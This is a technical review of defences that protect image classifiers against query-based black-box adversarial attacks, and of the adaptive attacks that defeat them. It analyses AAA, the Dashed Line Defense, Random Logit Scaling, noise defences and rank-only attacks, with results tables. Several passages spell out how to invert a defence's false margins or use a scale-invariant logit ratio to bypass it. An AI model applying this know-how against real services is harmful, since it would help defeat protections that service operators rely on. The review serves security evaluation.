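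The attacker doesn't need to know the curve, its parameters or even that there is a defence. On the undefended RegNet-Y, switching direction made the attack only slightly less effective, leaving accuracy at 6.9%, compared with 3.1% for ordinary Square Attack. An attacker could therefore switch direction by default on that network, which weakens the argument that adapting to AAA takes extensive investigation. The loss was larger on the undefended MaxViT-T, which is partly a transformer. Switching direction left its accuracy at 39.1%, compared with 15.1% for the ordinary attack.

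### Misleading the direction of the search

Javeri and colleagues think AAA fails because its reversals don't last. They followed Square Attack for 100 steps on ten CIFAR-10 images and compared the gradient implied by the reported scores with the true one. Under AAA, the average angle between them soon settled at 8 to 10 degrees, so the scores indicated roughly the right direction for most of the run.

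Their own defence, Gradient Confusion, tries to keep that angle large. For each query, it computes how every logit changes with every pixel. It then searches for a nearby list of probabilities that has the same top class but implies a gradient pointing away from the true one. The average angle stayed at 25 to 28 degrees. The defender needs the network's gradients for every query, which adds about 15% to the running time, whereas AAA needs only the logits.

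On the vision transformer, the Pendulum attack succeeded on 30.12% of images against Gradient Confusion and 40.53% against AAA. Javeri and colleagues treat 30.12% as the worst case for Gradient Confusion because it was the higher of two adaptive results. But another of their tables shows ordinary Square Attack succeeding on 33.83%. Using that figure, Gradient Confusion still does better than AAA, but by 6.7 percentage points instead of 10.4.

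### The Dashed Line Defense

Fu and colleagues draw a different lesson from the reversal tactic. On a smooth curve, an attacker can follow each falling stretch and then each rising one, so they break the curve into pieces too short to follow. Their Dashed Line Defense uses two lines in each interval. If b is the lower end of the interval, ⌊l/τ⌋ × τ, the reported margin is one of

upper line: r = b + hτ + (1 − h) × (l − b)

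lower line: r = b + hτ − h × (l − b)

The parameter h, between 0 and 1, sets the height at which the lines meet. In the main tests, τ is 6 and h is 0.3. Each interval has 50 strips, which each cover 0.12 of true margin and alternate between the two lines. A true margin of 4 falls in a strip on the lower line, so the reported margin is 1.8 − 0.3 × 4 = 0.60. Small improvements from there have the following effect.

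| True margin | Line | Reported margin |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | lower | 0.60 |
| 3.9 | upper | 4.53 |
| 3.8 | lower | 0.66 |
| 3.7 | upper | 4.39 |

On the upper line, the reported margin correctly falls as the image improves, but on the lower line it rises. An ordinary attack that lands on the lower line gets stuck, because every better image in the same interval appears worse. If the attacker looks for higher values instead, the attack soon jumps to the upper line, where better images again appear worse.

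The strips must be neither too wide nor too unequal. Wide strips make the curve resemble linear AAA, so the reversal tactic works again. The tactic also worked when the upper strips took up less than 1.5% of each interval, and the defence weakened noticeably when they took up more than 90%.

The defence produces the false margin by changing only the score of the top class. It needs no optimisation, but it is not designed to keep the confidence calibrated.

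### What the theorem assumes

Fu and colleagues prove a bound, under three assumptions, for a random version of the defence. For each query, this version picks the upper line with probability p and the lower line otherwise.

1. The original image has a true margin of at least τ.
2. No step of the attack moves the image by more than a distance r.
3. Within the perturbation budget, two images no more than r apart differ by less than ε/2 in every class score.

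The second and third together mean that one step changes the true margin by less than ε. (Here ε measures a change in scores, not in pixels.) An ordinary attack with unlimited queries then succeeds with probability at most

p^⌊(τ − ε)/ε⌋

The proof considers the last interval the attack crosses before the label changes. Because the attack takes small steps, it has to accept several images in that interval, all of them on the upper line. A single image on the lower line ends the attack, unless that image is already within one step of success.

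With τ = 6 and p = 1/2, the bound is 1/32 when ε is 1 and about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ when ε is 0.1. Once ε exceeds 3, the exponent is zero and the bound is 1, which rules out nothing.

Square Attack takes large steps. On VGG-16, its initial stripes alone often changed the label, crossing the whole margin in a single step.

The measured results also show that the assumptions often fail. Ordinary Square Attack broke 23.1% of the RegNet-Y photographs when Fu and colleagues used the random version and 23.6% with the fixed strips. Those rates reflect good protection by the standards of the field, but they are far from exponentially small.

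A second theorem covers the reversal tactic. Under the same assumptions, the expected number of changes of direction is at least

2 × ⌊(τ − 2ε)/ε⌋ × p × (1 − p)

For τ = 6, p = 1/2 and ε = 0.1, this comes to 29 changes. At 23 failures each, they would take about 670 queries, and the attacker in these experiments had 2,500. The theorem therefore guarantees extra work for the attacker but doesn't guarantee that the attack will fail.

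### How bad is the worst case?

Fu and colleagues attacked 1,000 photographs that each network classified correctly, so accuracy starts at 100% (slightly less with input noise, which changes some predictions). They combined Square Attack with four rules for keeping a new image: the ordinary rule, the reversal tactic, "exploration" and "annealing". Exploration keeps a worse image half the time. Annealing keeps a worse image with probability exp(−increase/t), where t starts at 25, shrinks by 0.3% per step and returns to 25 after 20 steps without a new image. (This t is also called a temperature, but it is unrelated to softmax.) The table gives accuracy under attack for RegNet-Y.

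| Rule | Undefended | Input noise | AAA, linear | AAA, sine | Dashed Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.1% | 49.8% | 79.9% | 61.7% | 76.4% |
| Exploration | 32.4% | 56.7% | 76.7% | 62.1% | 69.4% |
| Annealing | 61.5% | 62.5% | 68.5% | 62.6% | 66.3% |
| Reversal | 6.9% | 57.6% | 17.5% | 41.5% | 77.7% |

Fu and colleagues take the lowest figure in each column as that defence's worst case. By this measure the Dashed Line Defense does best, with 66.3%, compared with 49.8% for input noise, 41.5% for sine AAA and 17.5% for linear AAA. It also came first on the other two networks.

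But its worst case comes from annealing, which is a weak attack even without a defence. Annealing left 61.5% accuracy on the undefended network, where ordinary Square Attack left 3.1%. The Dashed Line Defense raised accuracy against annealing by less than 5 percentage points. On MaxViT-T, with an L2 budget of 10 and up to 1,500 queries, it did not raise accuracy, which was 81.6% without the defence and 81.5% with it.

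The settings explain part of this weakness. At the start, with t at 25, an image whose reported margin is 4 higher than before still has an 85% chance of being kept, so the search is close to random. Without a reset, t takes more than a thousand steps to fall to 1. Fu and colleagues say they tuned these settings in the attacker's favour, and the rule may well be the best of its kind against the dashed lines. But because it ignores most of the scores, it is a poor test of how much information those lines hide.

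Fu and colleagues describe the worst-case result as a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither side would gain by changing its own. Their table contradicts this, because against annealing, a defender using the Dashed Line Defense would gain by switching to linear AAA, which keeps 68.5%. They have found the defence with the best guaranteed result against the four rules they tried, and a fifth rule could lower that result.

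### Reading the true margin off the lines

Such a rule isn't hard to construct. In the first interval, every value on the upper line is at least 1.8 and every value on the lower line is at most 1.8. The reported margin therefore gives away which line it came from. An attacker who knows h and τ can undo the defence:

- if r is above 1.8, the true margin is (r − 1.8) / 0.7
- if r is below 1.8, the true margin is (1.8 − r) / 0.3

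A reported margin of 4.53 gives a true margin of 3.9, and one of 0.60 gives 4. The attacker treats the other intervals the same way after subtracting b, which is r rounded down to a multiple of τ. The attacker doesn't need to know how the strips alternate. Once the true margins are restored, Square Attack is in effect running against the undefended network, where it left 3.1% accuracy.

Fu and colleagues did not test this attack, so the conclusion rests on their formulas. It also assumes that the service returns logits, or probabilities with enough digits to recover the logit margin. An attacker who doesn't know h and τ could probably estimate them by changing an image very gradually and recording the reported margins. Within each interval, these margins would fall on two lines whose slopes give h. The points where the lines meet in successive intervals would be τ apart.

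They do describe a similar attack on their random version. The attacker sends the same image until two different answers come back, takes the larger one, which must be from the upper line, and minimises that. They say this takes five queries per image when p = 1/2, but the average is three, since after the first answer each further query has an even chance of coming from the other line. Because of this attack, they recommend fixed strips, which always give the same answer for the same image. But since the lines don't overlap, an attacker who knows where they meet needs only one query in either version.

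The sine curve is harder to undo than the linear one. A reported margin of 3 can come from a true margin of 3, from one between 0 and 1, or from one between 5 and 6. The calibration step blurs the values further. In linear AAA, only the calibration step adds ambiguity. With α = 1 and a reported margin between 0 and 6, the attacker can estimate the true margin by subtracting the reported margin from 6.

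### Attackers who ignore the scores

Neither AAA nor the Dashed Line Defense is meant to stop an attacker who uses only the top label, as Chen and colleagues and Fu and colleagues both concede. Chen and colleagues consider this gap acceptable because top-label attacks usually need thousands of queries, while Square Attack needs dozens. They also exclude white-box attacks and attacks that transfer examples from another network, and they say AutoAttack would overstate the robustness of a network protected by AAA.

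Their own measurements show that this depends on the perturbation budget. They ran RamBoAttack, which uses only the top label, against the undefended CIFAR-10 network, and Square Attack against the same network with AAA. Each attack had 2,500 queries.

| L2 budget | RamBoAttack, undefended | Square Attack, with AAA |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 94.10% | 82.38% |
| 2.0 | 69.50% | 72.99% |
| 2.5 | 10.38% | 63.46% |

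Because AAA hardly ever changes a label, RamBoAttack should do about as well with the defence as without it. At a budget of 1.5, RamBoAttack is nearly harmless, and an attacker would do better using the misleading scores. At 2.5, it would reduce accuracy to about 10%, compared with 63% for Square Attack. A budget of 2.5, spread evenly over the image, changes each pixel value by 11.5 steps out of 255, slightly less than the 12.75 that Dashtbani and colleagues allowed.

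## Random Logit Scaling

AAA and the Dashed Line Defense return the same false margin every time they meet the same true one, so an attacker can work out the pattern. Random Logit Scaling (RLS), the defence that Dashtbani and colleagues proposed, has no fixed pattern. For each query it draws a fresh number m and multiplies every logit by it:

z′ = m × z, with m drawn uniformly between a and b

Multiplying by m is the same as dividing by a temperature of 1/m, so each query gets its own temperature. The two main ranges for m, 0.5 to 10 and 0.5 to 1,000, correspond to temperatures from 2 down to 0.1 and from 2 down to 0.001. RLS flattens the output probabilities only when m is below 1, which happens on about 5% of queries in the narrow range and 0.05% in the wide one. It therefore nearly always sharpens them, by an amount the attacker can't predict. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the attacker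 knows everything about the defence except the value of m, receives the scaled logits, and may send the same image repeatedly, up to 10,000 queries in all.

### Why the label survives and comparisons don't

The effect on any two classes i and j follows from the softmax formula:

p′ᵢ / p′ⱼ = (pᵢ / pⱼ)^m

Because m is positive, the order of the classes and the label stay the same, as they do at any fixed temperature.

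RLS can reverse the order of two images' margins because it scales them by different numbers, whereas a fixed temperature scales both by the same number. Suppose a square lowers the cat photograph's logit margin from 1 to 0.8. If m is 2 on the first query and 5 on the second, the reported margins are 2 and 4, and Square Attack discards a useful square. In the wide range, the improved image has the lower reported margin only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a square that changed nothing.

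As with noise, Square Attack's record of its lowest margin makes this worse, because the lowest reading may be due more to a small m than to a good image. Over 100 queries in the wide range, the smallest m averages about 10. If that m was applied to an image with a true margin of 1, the recorded margin is 10, and an image with half that true margin has only a 2% chance of beating it, since m must be below 20. Tests of other ranges fit this account. With b at 10, lowering a from 0.5 to 0.1 cut Square Attack's success rate from 69.3% to 57.9%, presumably because smaller values of m leave records that are harder to beat.

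Gradient estimators have a different problem, which is noise. Two draws from the wide range differ by 333 on average, so two readings of the same image with a margin of 1 differ by about 333. A probing step that lowers the true margin by 0.002 changes the reading by about 1, and the attacker would need a great many queries to detect that change.

RLS can't hide success, though. A negative margin stays negative at every m, so the attacker always knows when the label has changed.

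### Defences that add noise

Earlier random defences add noise instead of changing the scale, and they differ mainly in where they add it.

Input-noise defences add noise to the image before it reaches the network. Query attacks rely on the output corresponding to exactly the input the attacker sent, an assumption that is rarely stated. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, break this assumption with a small amount of noise. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, add Gaussian noise to each query and find that the protection depends on how large this noise is relative to the changes the attacker makes while probing. They also train the network further on noisy images so that it tolerates more noise.

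The feature noise defence adds random noise to the network's intermediate layers. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) links the defence's strength to the variance of the noise and to how the model behaves near the input. The right amount of noise varies a lot between networks. When Dashtbani and colleagues tuned it for their comparison, they chose 0.35 for one network and 3.0 for another.

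*Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Aithal and Li, 2022) adds noise to the logits only when confidence is low, because attacks often need images close to the boundary between two classes. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) also adds noise to the outputs, and reports that a small amount cut the success rate of one black-box attack to 1%. Later tests of this approach had much less favourable results.

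All these defences can change the label when the top two classes are close, so they reduce accuracy somewhat, and more noise reduces it further. In tests by Fu and colleagues on RegNet-Y, input noise at 0.01 changed the label of 2.3% of the photographs the network had classified correctly, and noise at 0.02 changed 4.3%. Doubling the noise raised accuracy under ordinary Square Attack from 49.8% to 53.8%, but lowered it under the annealing version from 62.5% to 58.4%.

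### Results on CIFAR-10

Dashtbani and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries per image. The first column shows how much each defence reduced accuracy on clean images, in percentage points, and the other columns show attack success rates.

| Defence | Accuracy lost | NES | Bandits | Square Attack | SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
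| Input noise, 0.01 | 0.78 | 96.3% | 46.6% | 89.8% | 73.7% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | 3.44 | 88.4% | 54.9% | 79.0% | 60.3% |
| Feature noise | 0.64 | 84.9% | 57.5% | 70.9% | 45.1% |
| Logit noise | 0.44 | 87.4% | 51.1% | 66.2% | 43.1% |
| RLS, 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 79.4% | 25.7% | 59.9% | 18.8% |
| RLS, 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 73.0% | 1.6% | 43.1% | 17.9% |

On this network, RLS beat every noise defence against every attack without changing any labels. The results on other networks were similar. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the wide range held NES to 56.9%, Bandits to 27.5% and Square Attack to 48.5%. Among the three networks in the CIFAR-10 tests, the only exception was a WideResNet, where the stronger input noise did slightly better than RLS against NES but lowered accuracy by 3.95 points.

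NES probably does better than the others because it doesn't compare each query with the best result so far, and a bad batch of 30 queries affects only one step. Bandits also estimates gradients but almost never succeeded, and the reason is less obvious. Javeri and colleagues suspect that RLS turns some outputs into a probability of one for the top class and zero for the rest, which would leave a gradient close to zero. They measured the angle between the true gradient and the one implied by the outputs under RLS, and found some angles near 0 degrees and others near 90. The formula gives an angle near zero when m stays the same, because a common factor changes a gradient's length but not its direction. The protection must therefore come from mixing different values of m, or from outputs saturating at one and zero.

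Most of Square Attack's successes against the wide range came early. They took 92 queries on average, and on ImageNet only 14, compared with 74 for the undefended network. In a separate run on CIFAR-10, the success rate was 44.5% after both 1,000 and 5,000 queries. Dashtbani and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine robustness, because extra queries hardly help. But RLS removes no adversarial examples, so the plateau shows only that this search gets stuck. The attack then succeeds only by luck, when the initial stripes or one of the first large squares happens to change the label outright. This happens much more often with a larger perturbation budget. At 0.1 instead of 0.05, Square Attack succeeded on 85.5% of the CIFAR-10 images, in 38 queries on average.

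The 43% figure, which comes from a random sample of 1,000 test images, may also be too low. When Dashtbani and colleagues ran Square Attack on all 10,000, its success rate was 53.0% against the wide range and 69.3% against the narrow one. The difference of about ten points between 43% and 53.0% is several times the sampling error, so something else about the two runs must have differed, and the larger run is probably safer to rely on.

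### The cost in confidence

RLS preserves accuracy but worsens calibration. The ResNet-18's expected calibration error rose from 2.68% to 4.01% with the narrow range and to 4.48% with the wide one. Logit noise and feature noise left it almost unchanged, at 2.63% and 2.67%.

An increase of less than two points matters here because the network was right on 95.53% of the test images, which leaves an error rate of only 4.47%. A classifier that reports a confidence of exactly 1 on every image has a calibration error equal to its error rate. With the wide range, the served confidence is evidently close to 1 on nearly every image, so it gives almost no help to an honest user who wants to pass doubtful images to a person.

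Average distortion is misleading for the same reason. On CIFAR-10, RLS changed the class probabilities about as much as the noise defences did, because the network was already nearly certain about most images and sharpening could change them little. On ImageNet, where networks are less certain, Javeri and colleagues found that the absolute changes in the class probabilities added up to an average of 0.33 for the narrow range of RLS, 0.26 for logit noise and 0.11 for input noise.

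Dashtbani and colleagues accept this trade-off and recommend RLS mainly for services where the top class matters most. But such a service could return only the label, so a score-based attack would have no scores to use. RLS should therefore be judged by how much useful confidence information it preserves, and with the wide range it preserves very little.

### Averaging repeated queries

Attackers can average repeated queries, as they can against the noise defences. This is called expectation over transformation (EOT), and k is the number of queries averaged at each step. The average of many draws of m is close to the middle of the range, so the averaged logits are close to the true logits multiplied by a constant, and comparisons become reliable again.

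Averaging is slow because averaging k queries reduces the error only by a factor of √k. For the wide range, a single reading of the logit margin is typically off by 58% of its average value. The error falls to 18% with ten queries and 6% with a hundred. A square that lowers the margin from 1 to 0.8 is therefore hard to detect at k = 10 and fairly clear at k = 100.

The table gives Square Attack's success rate against the ResNet-18. The first three rows come from a test with 2,000 images and up to 1,000 steps per image, so k = 10 allowed 10,000 queries. The last three come from a separate test with 1,000 images.

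| Queries per step (k) | RLS, 0.5 to 10 | RLS, 0.5 to 1,000 | Logit noise | Input noise, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5% | 36.3% | 56.5% | 56.8% |
| 5 | 50.5% | 41.2% | 66.4% | 77.4% |
| 10 | 55.5% | 42.5% | 69.9% | 82.7% |
| 25 | 62.5% | 75.7% | 87.2% | 97.0% |
| 50 | 72.2% | 70.1% | 88.9% | 92.8% |
| 100 | 74.1% | 73.2% | 84.4% | 83.7% |

Up to k = 10, the wide range resists the attack well, and Dashtbani and colleagues conclude that a wider range forces the attacker to average more queries. From k = 25 on, it has no consistent advantage, and the attack succeeds on 70% to 76% of the images. At k = 25, a successful attack on the wide range took only 889 queries on average. RLS still did better than the noise defences at every k, but an attacker who knows only that the defence is random can defeat it on most images.

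The advantage at small k is a little odd, because relative to its average, m varies almost as much in the narrow range (52%) as in the wide one (58%). The choice of range should hardly matter if the attack averages logits, but it would matter a great deal if the attack averages probabilities. In 32-bit arithmetic, an image with a logit margin of 1 gets a top probability of exactly 1 whenever m exceeds about 17, which is 98% of draws in the wide range. A batch of ten answers then has only a 15% chance of containing an informative one, while a batch of a hundred has about an 80% chance. This suggests that saturation, which also protected the sharpened text classifiers, provides much of the protection attributed to randomness. A test with m fixed at 500 would settle the matter, but the published comparison covers only random settings.

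Averaging also leaves an attack fewer steps for the same number of queries. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* tested its feature noise against averaging with k = 5 and k = 10, and found that averaging weakened random defences even when the total number of queries stayed the same.

### A ratio that m cannot change

Averaging tries to estimate the true scores by wearing down the randomness. An attacker may not need to. Taking logarithms of the equation for two classes gives

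z′ᵢ − z′ⱼ = m × (zᵢ − zⱼ)

so within one answer, every gap between two logits grows or shrinks by the same m. Dividing one gap by another removes m altogether. With the logits sorted from the largest down, the attacker could use

R = (z₍₁₎ − z₍₂₎) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

The cat photograph has logits 4, 3 and 1, so R is 1/3. After a square changes the logits to 3.9, 3.1 and 1, R is 0.8/2.9, or 0.276.

| Image | m | Logits returned | Margin returned | R |
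|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 8, 6, 2 | 2 | 0.333 |
| Original | 9 | 36, 27, 9 | 9 | 0.333 |
| With the square | 0.5 | 1.95, 1.55, 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.276 |
| With the square | 5 | 19.5, 15.5, 5 | 4 | 0.276 |

Depending on the random draw, the returned margin can be higher or lower for the improved image than for the original, but R is always lower for the improved image and needs only one query per image. R also reaches zero exactly when the top two classes tie, so minimising it leads to a change of label. While the classifier is right, R is the difference-of-logits-ratio loss of Croce and Hein with the sign reversed. They designed the loss for white-box attacks, but an attacker can compute its value from the scores alone.

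Dashtbani and colleagues argue that RLS also protects against attacks with other objectives, because it corrupts the scores that any objective relies on, but by their own equation R is an exception. If the service returns logits, as they assume, R is the same with and without RLS, apart from rounding. A Square Attack that minimised R and made the same random choices would accept and reject the same squares in both cases and break the same images after the same number of queries, so RLS would add no protection.

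Nobody appears to have published such a test. Dashtbani and colleagues tried averaging as their adaptive attack. Javeri and colleagues tested two attacks on a vision transformer protected by the narrow range, and got success rates of 36.2% with averaging and 23.6% with the Pendulum attack. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) also removes the effect of scale, but it uses angles measured inside the network, which an attacker who only sends queries cannot see.

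The nearest precedent predates RLS. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) built a tool that assembles attacks from standard parts and searches for the combination that works best against a given defence. The parts include NES, Square Attack, averaging over repeated queries, and Croce and Hein's loss, which can be computed from either logits or probabilities. The tool found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on 10 of the 24 defences tested. It could in principle have assembled an attack of this kind, though they designed it for evaluators with access to the model's implementation.

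The formula implies that RLS fails against an attack on R, but this remains untested. The test would be easy because it doesn't require the defence. One would run Square Attack on an ordinary network, with R in place of the margin, and count the successes.

That number could be lower than the 100% that the margin achieves, since R is a less direct guide. If a square changes the logits from 4, 3 and 1 to 4, 3.3 and 2.9, the margin falls from 1 to 0.7, but R rises from 0.33 to 0.64 because fox has caught up too, so the attack would reject a square that had helped. Conversely, lowering fox from 1 to 0 reduces R to 0.25 without bringing dog any closer to the top class. With ten or a thousand classes, the attacker could reduce both problems by dividing the margin by the top class's lead over the average class, or by the standard deviation of all the logits. Both divisors also grow in proportion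 to m.

### Where the ratio is unavailable

A classifier with two classes has only one gap, so the attacker cannot take a ratio of gaps. Each query returns m times the margin, and the attacker has to combine repeated readings. Taking the largest reading works better than averaging because m never exceeds b, so the largest of k reported margins lies just below b times the true margin. With ten queries in the wide range, the largest reading varies by about 9%, compared with 18% for the average. With a hundred queries, the figures are 1% and 6%. This method needs logits, since the largest probabilities all round to 1.

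Saturation is a more serious obstacle when the service returns probabilities. The attacker can compute R from the logarithms of their ratios, but only if the third probability has not rounded to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, that happens once the scaled gap to the top class passes about 103. The cat photograph's gap to fox is 3, so R is readable for any m below about 34. This is always the case in the narrow range, and on 3.4% of queries in the wide range. The attacker needs only one readable answer, and could get it by resending the image about 30 times on average. Networks with larger gaps would need more queries. At a gap of 30, m has to be below 3.4, which happens about once in 340 queries, so the attack would be very slow.

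Services can also round the probabilities or return only the top classes. At m = 2, the cat photograph's probabilities are 0.879, 0.119 and 0.002 to three decimals, which gives an R of 0.329, close to the true 0.333. With two decimals, the third probability is 0.00 and the attacker can't calculate R. A service that returns only the top two classes reveals a single gap, and one that returns only the top class reveals none. In those cases the attacker has to go back to averaging, or use the order of the classes and the label, which don't depend on m.

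## Attacks on ranked labels without scores

Random Logit Scaling, like a fixed temperature, does not change the order of the classes, and an attacker can use that order without seeing their scores. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues built an attack for services that return the top k classes with their scores, then adapted it to work without them by substituting a score that the attacker computes from the ranks.

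### Starting from the target class

Suppose the attacker wants the classifier to label the cat photograph as a dog. If the service returns only its top few classes, dog may not be among them, and the attacker then has no dog score to raise. Ilyas and colleagues therefore start with a real photograph of a dog and gradually make it look like the cat. With the settings they list for ImageNet, this partial-information attack runs as follows.

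1. Take a photograph of a dog and clip it so that no pixel value is more than 0.5 from the cat photograph, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Estimate which direction raises the probability of dog. The gradient estimator NES does this with 50 queries, trying 25 random directions forwards and backwards.
3. Step in that direction and reduce the permitted distance from the cat photograph by 0.001.
4. If dog has dropped out of the top k, try a smaller step. If even the smallest step fails, go back to the previous distance and reduce it by half as much.
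5. Repeat from step 2 until the distance is down to 0.05 and dog is the top class.

When k is 1, dog must remain the top label throughout. Every image along the way therefore fools the classifier, but the early ones still look like a dog to a person. A larger k gives the attacker more freedom, because dog can drop to, say, fifth place and return to the top later.

Going from 0.5 to 0.05 in steps of 0.001 takes at least 450 rounds, or 22,500 queries for the gradients alone. An attacker who receives every probability can start at the cat photograph and skip these rounds, which probably explains much of the difference in the number of queries the two attacks need.

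### Replacing the score with a rank

Without scores, the attacker still knows where dog stands in the list. Ilyas and colleagues turn this position into a discretised score:

R(x) = k − rank(x)

Here rank(x) is the position of the target class, counting from 1. With k = 5, first place scores 4 and fifth place scores 0. The formula doesn't define a score for when the target class drops off the list, since the attacker can no longer see its rank. Counting it as sixth, with a score of −1, would be a natural choice.

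On its own, R is a poor guide. A small change to the image usually leaves every class where it was, so R doesn't move and the attacker can't estimate a slope. Ilyas and colleagues get around this by adding random noise to the image many times and averaging the results:

Ŝ(x) = (1/n) × Σᵢ R(x + μδᵢ)

Each δᵢ is a fresh list of random numbers between −1 and 1, one per pixel value. The attack uses a noise level μ of 0.001 and n = 50 copies. If dog's score is far below that of the class above it, dog keeps the same rank in nearly every copy. If the two scores are close, dog overtakes that class in some copies, and the average rises.

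In this example, k = 5 and blending in more of the cat photograph has pushed dog down to fourth place, behind cat, lynx and fox. The table shows dog recovering to second place, with ten noisy copies instead of 50.

| Image | Rank of dog | R | Rank of dog in ten noisy copies | Ŝ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 4 | 1 | 4 in eight copies, 3 in two | 1.2 |
| After a small step | 4 | 1 | 4 in five copies, 3 in five | 1.5 |
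| After several more steps | 2 | 3 | 1 in one copy, 2 in seven, 3 in two | 2.9 |

The small step leaves both the rank and R unchanged, but Ŝ rises from 1.2 to 1.5 because dog now ranks above fox more often. The average therefore replaces the probability of dog used in the partial-information attack.

To find a good step, the attacker applies NES to Ŝ:

g = (1 / 50σ) × Σ [Ŝ(x + σu) − Ŝ(x − σu)] × u

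The sum runs over 25 random directions u. The parameter σ, also 0.001, sets how far the attacker probes. If Ŝ is 1.5 on one side of the image and 0.9 on the other, that direction gets a weight of 0.6. A direction with values of 1.1 and 1.3 gets −0.2, which shifts the estimate slightly in the opposite direction. The rest of the attack is unchanged, including the gradual approach to the cat photograph.

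Each Ŝ takes 50 queries and each gradient takes 50 values of Ŝ, so one gradient takes 2,500 queries. The estimate is useless wherever the noise doesn't change dog's rank in any of the copies. With k = 1, Ŝ depends only on the share of copies that the classifier still labels dog, so it has a slope only near the boundary where dog loses first place. Shrinking the permitted distance brings the image to that boundary, and at k = 1 the method closely resembles the boundary-following attacks that other researchers were developing at the time.

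(The noise is also very small. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one step on the 0-to-255 scale, so saving the copies as ordinary image files would round it away. Against a service that accepts only such files, the attacker would need larger values of μ and σ.)

### Why scaling the scores makes no difference

A defence that multiplies every logit by the same positive number does not change the ranked list of classes. R depends only on this list, Ŝ averages values of R, and g combines values of Ŝ. The check that dog is still in the top k also uses only the list. The same random directions and noise therefore lead to the same adversarial image, after the same number of queries, with or without the defence.

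The argument holds for every fixed temperature. It also holds for Random Logit Scaling, which changes the multiplier with every query, because each ranked list comes from a single query and so uses one multiplier. The attack doesn't need the ratio of logit gaps, and it works on services that return no scores.

Defences that reshape the scores differ in whether they can change the ranked list. The Dashed Line Defense alters only the top class's score and keeps that class on top, so the ranked list is unchanged. Adversarial Attack on Attackers adjusts all the logits to obtain a false margin, and its objective does not constrain the order of the lower classes. It could therefore change a list of five labels, but it would have almost no effect when only the top label is returned (k = 1).

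A scaling defence can also damage the lower part of the list if the service sorts rounded probabilities instead of logits. At T = 0.01, any class whose logit is more than about 1.03 below the highest gets a probability of exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic, so the service would have to order those classes arbitrarily. Sorting the logits avoids this, and the top label is the same either way.

### What hiding the scores cost the attacker

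Ilyas and colleagues tested all three levels of access on InceptionV3, an ImageNet classifier with 78% accuracy. They picked a random target class for each photograph and limited the perturbation to an L-infinity norm of 0.05.

| What the attacker received | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
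| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

Removing the last score multiplied the median number of queries by about 54, nearly all of it because 50 noisy copies replace each score. Dividing each median by the number of queries per gradient estimate gives about 990 estimates with the top score and 1,080 without it, so each step based on ranks seems to have been about as useful as one based on the score.

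Sampling error alone could explain the gap between the success rates of 93.6% and 90%, because the run without scores used only 100 photographs, while each of the others used 1,000.

At the time, Clarifai, a company that sold image recognition, charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that rate, the median attack would have cost about $22 with all the probabilities, $113 with the top score and $6,500 with labels only. A defence that destroyed all the information in the scores but left the labels alone would have made the attack about 300 times as expensive, but the attack would still have succeeded on most photographs. Not returning scores would have had the same effect.

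### What a longer ranking adds

Both restricted runs used k = 1, so the 90% figure measures an attack that uses only the top label. That experiment did not test the part of the method that exploits a longer list.

A longer list ought to help in two ways. It gives the attacker more places where a small change alters the rank, instead of a single boundary around first place. If the target already appears in the list for the original photograph, the attacker can also start there and skip the slow approach from another image. With 1,000 classes, a random target and a list of five, that would seldom happen. (The theory of optimising from rankings doesn't settle the question, because it ranks inputs, not classes.)

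*Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the same work, has indirect evidence from an attack that did use scores. Given the top ten probabilities, the partial-information attack succeeded on 95.5% of photographs and needed 104,342 queries on average, 4.2 times the average with all the probabilities. In the 2018 tests, the attack with only the top probability needed 4.3 times the median with full scores. The nine extra scores therefore seem to have made little difference, though this compares means with medians and the attack may have changed between versions. That makes sense for this attack, which uses only the target's probability and treats the rest of the list as a limit on how far the target may fall.

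The closest direct test of list length comes from image search. *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) attacks systems that take a photograph and return the most similar product images. The attacker slightly alters the photograph so that the top k products appear in an order chosen in advance. The attacker sees the order of the results but no similarity scores.

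Zhou and colleagues measure progress by scoring every pair among the k products. A pair scores +1 if it is in the desired order, and −1 if it is in the wrong order or if either product has left the visible list. The overall score is the average over all pairs, so 0.4 means that 70% of the pairs are in the desired order. The unaltered photographs average 0 because they chose the desired orders at random.

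They then varied the length of the list. The table gives the average score after 1,000 queries for attacks with a budget of 4/255 that use SPSA, a gradient estimator closely related to NES.

| Image collection | Products to reorder | List shows only those products | List shows 50 | List shows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 5 | 0.360 | 0.407 | 0.407 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 0.251 | 0.397 | 0.400 |
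| Fashion-MNIST | 25 | 0.086 | 0.214 | 0.236 |
| Stanford Online Products | 5 | 0.154 | 0.287 | 0.284 |
| Stanford Online Products | 10 | 0.104 | 0.298 | 0.325 |
| Stanford Online Products | 25 | 0.025 | 0.130 | 0.229 |

Lengthening the list to 50 products helped the attacker a great deal, especially on the more varied Stanford collection. Showing the full ranking added little more unless the attacker wanted to reorder 25 products. However, the table overstates how much the missing information matters, because the same final order can score worse on a shorter list. A product that slips from tenth to eleventh place disappears from a list of ten, which hides its rank from the attacker and also lowers the score by definition.

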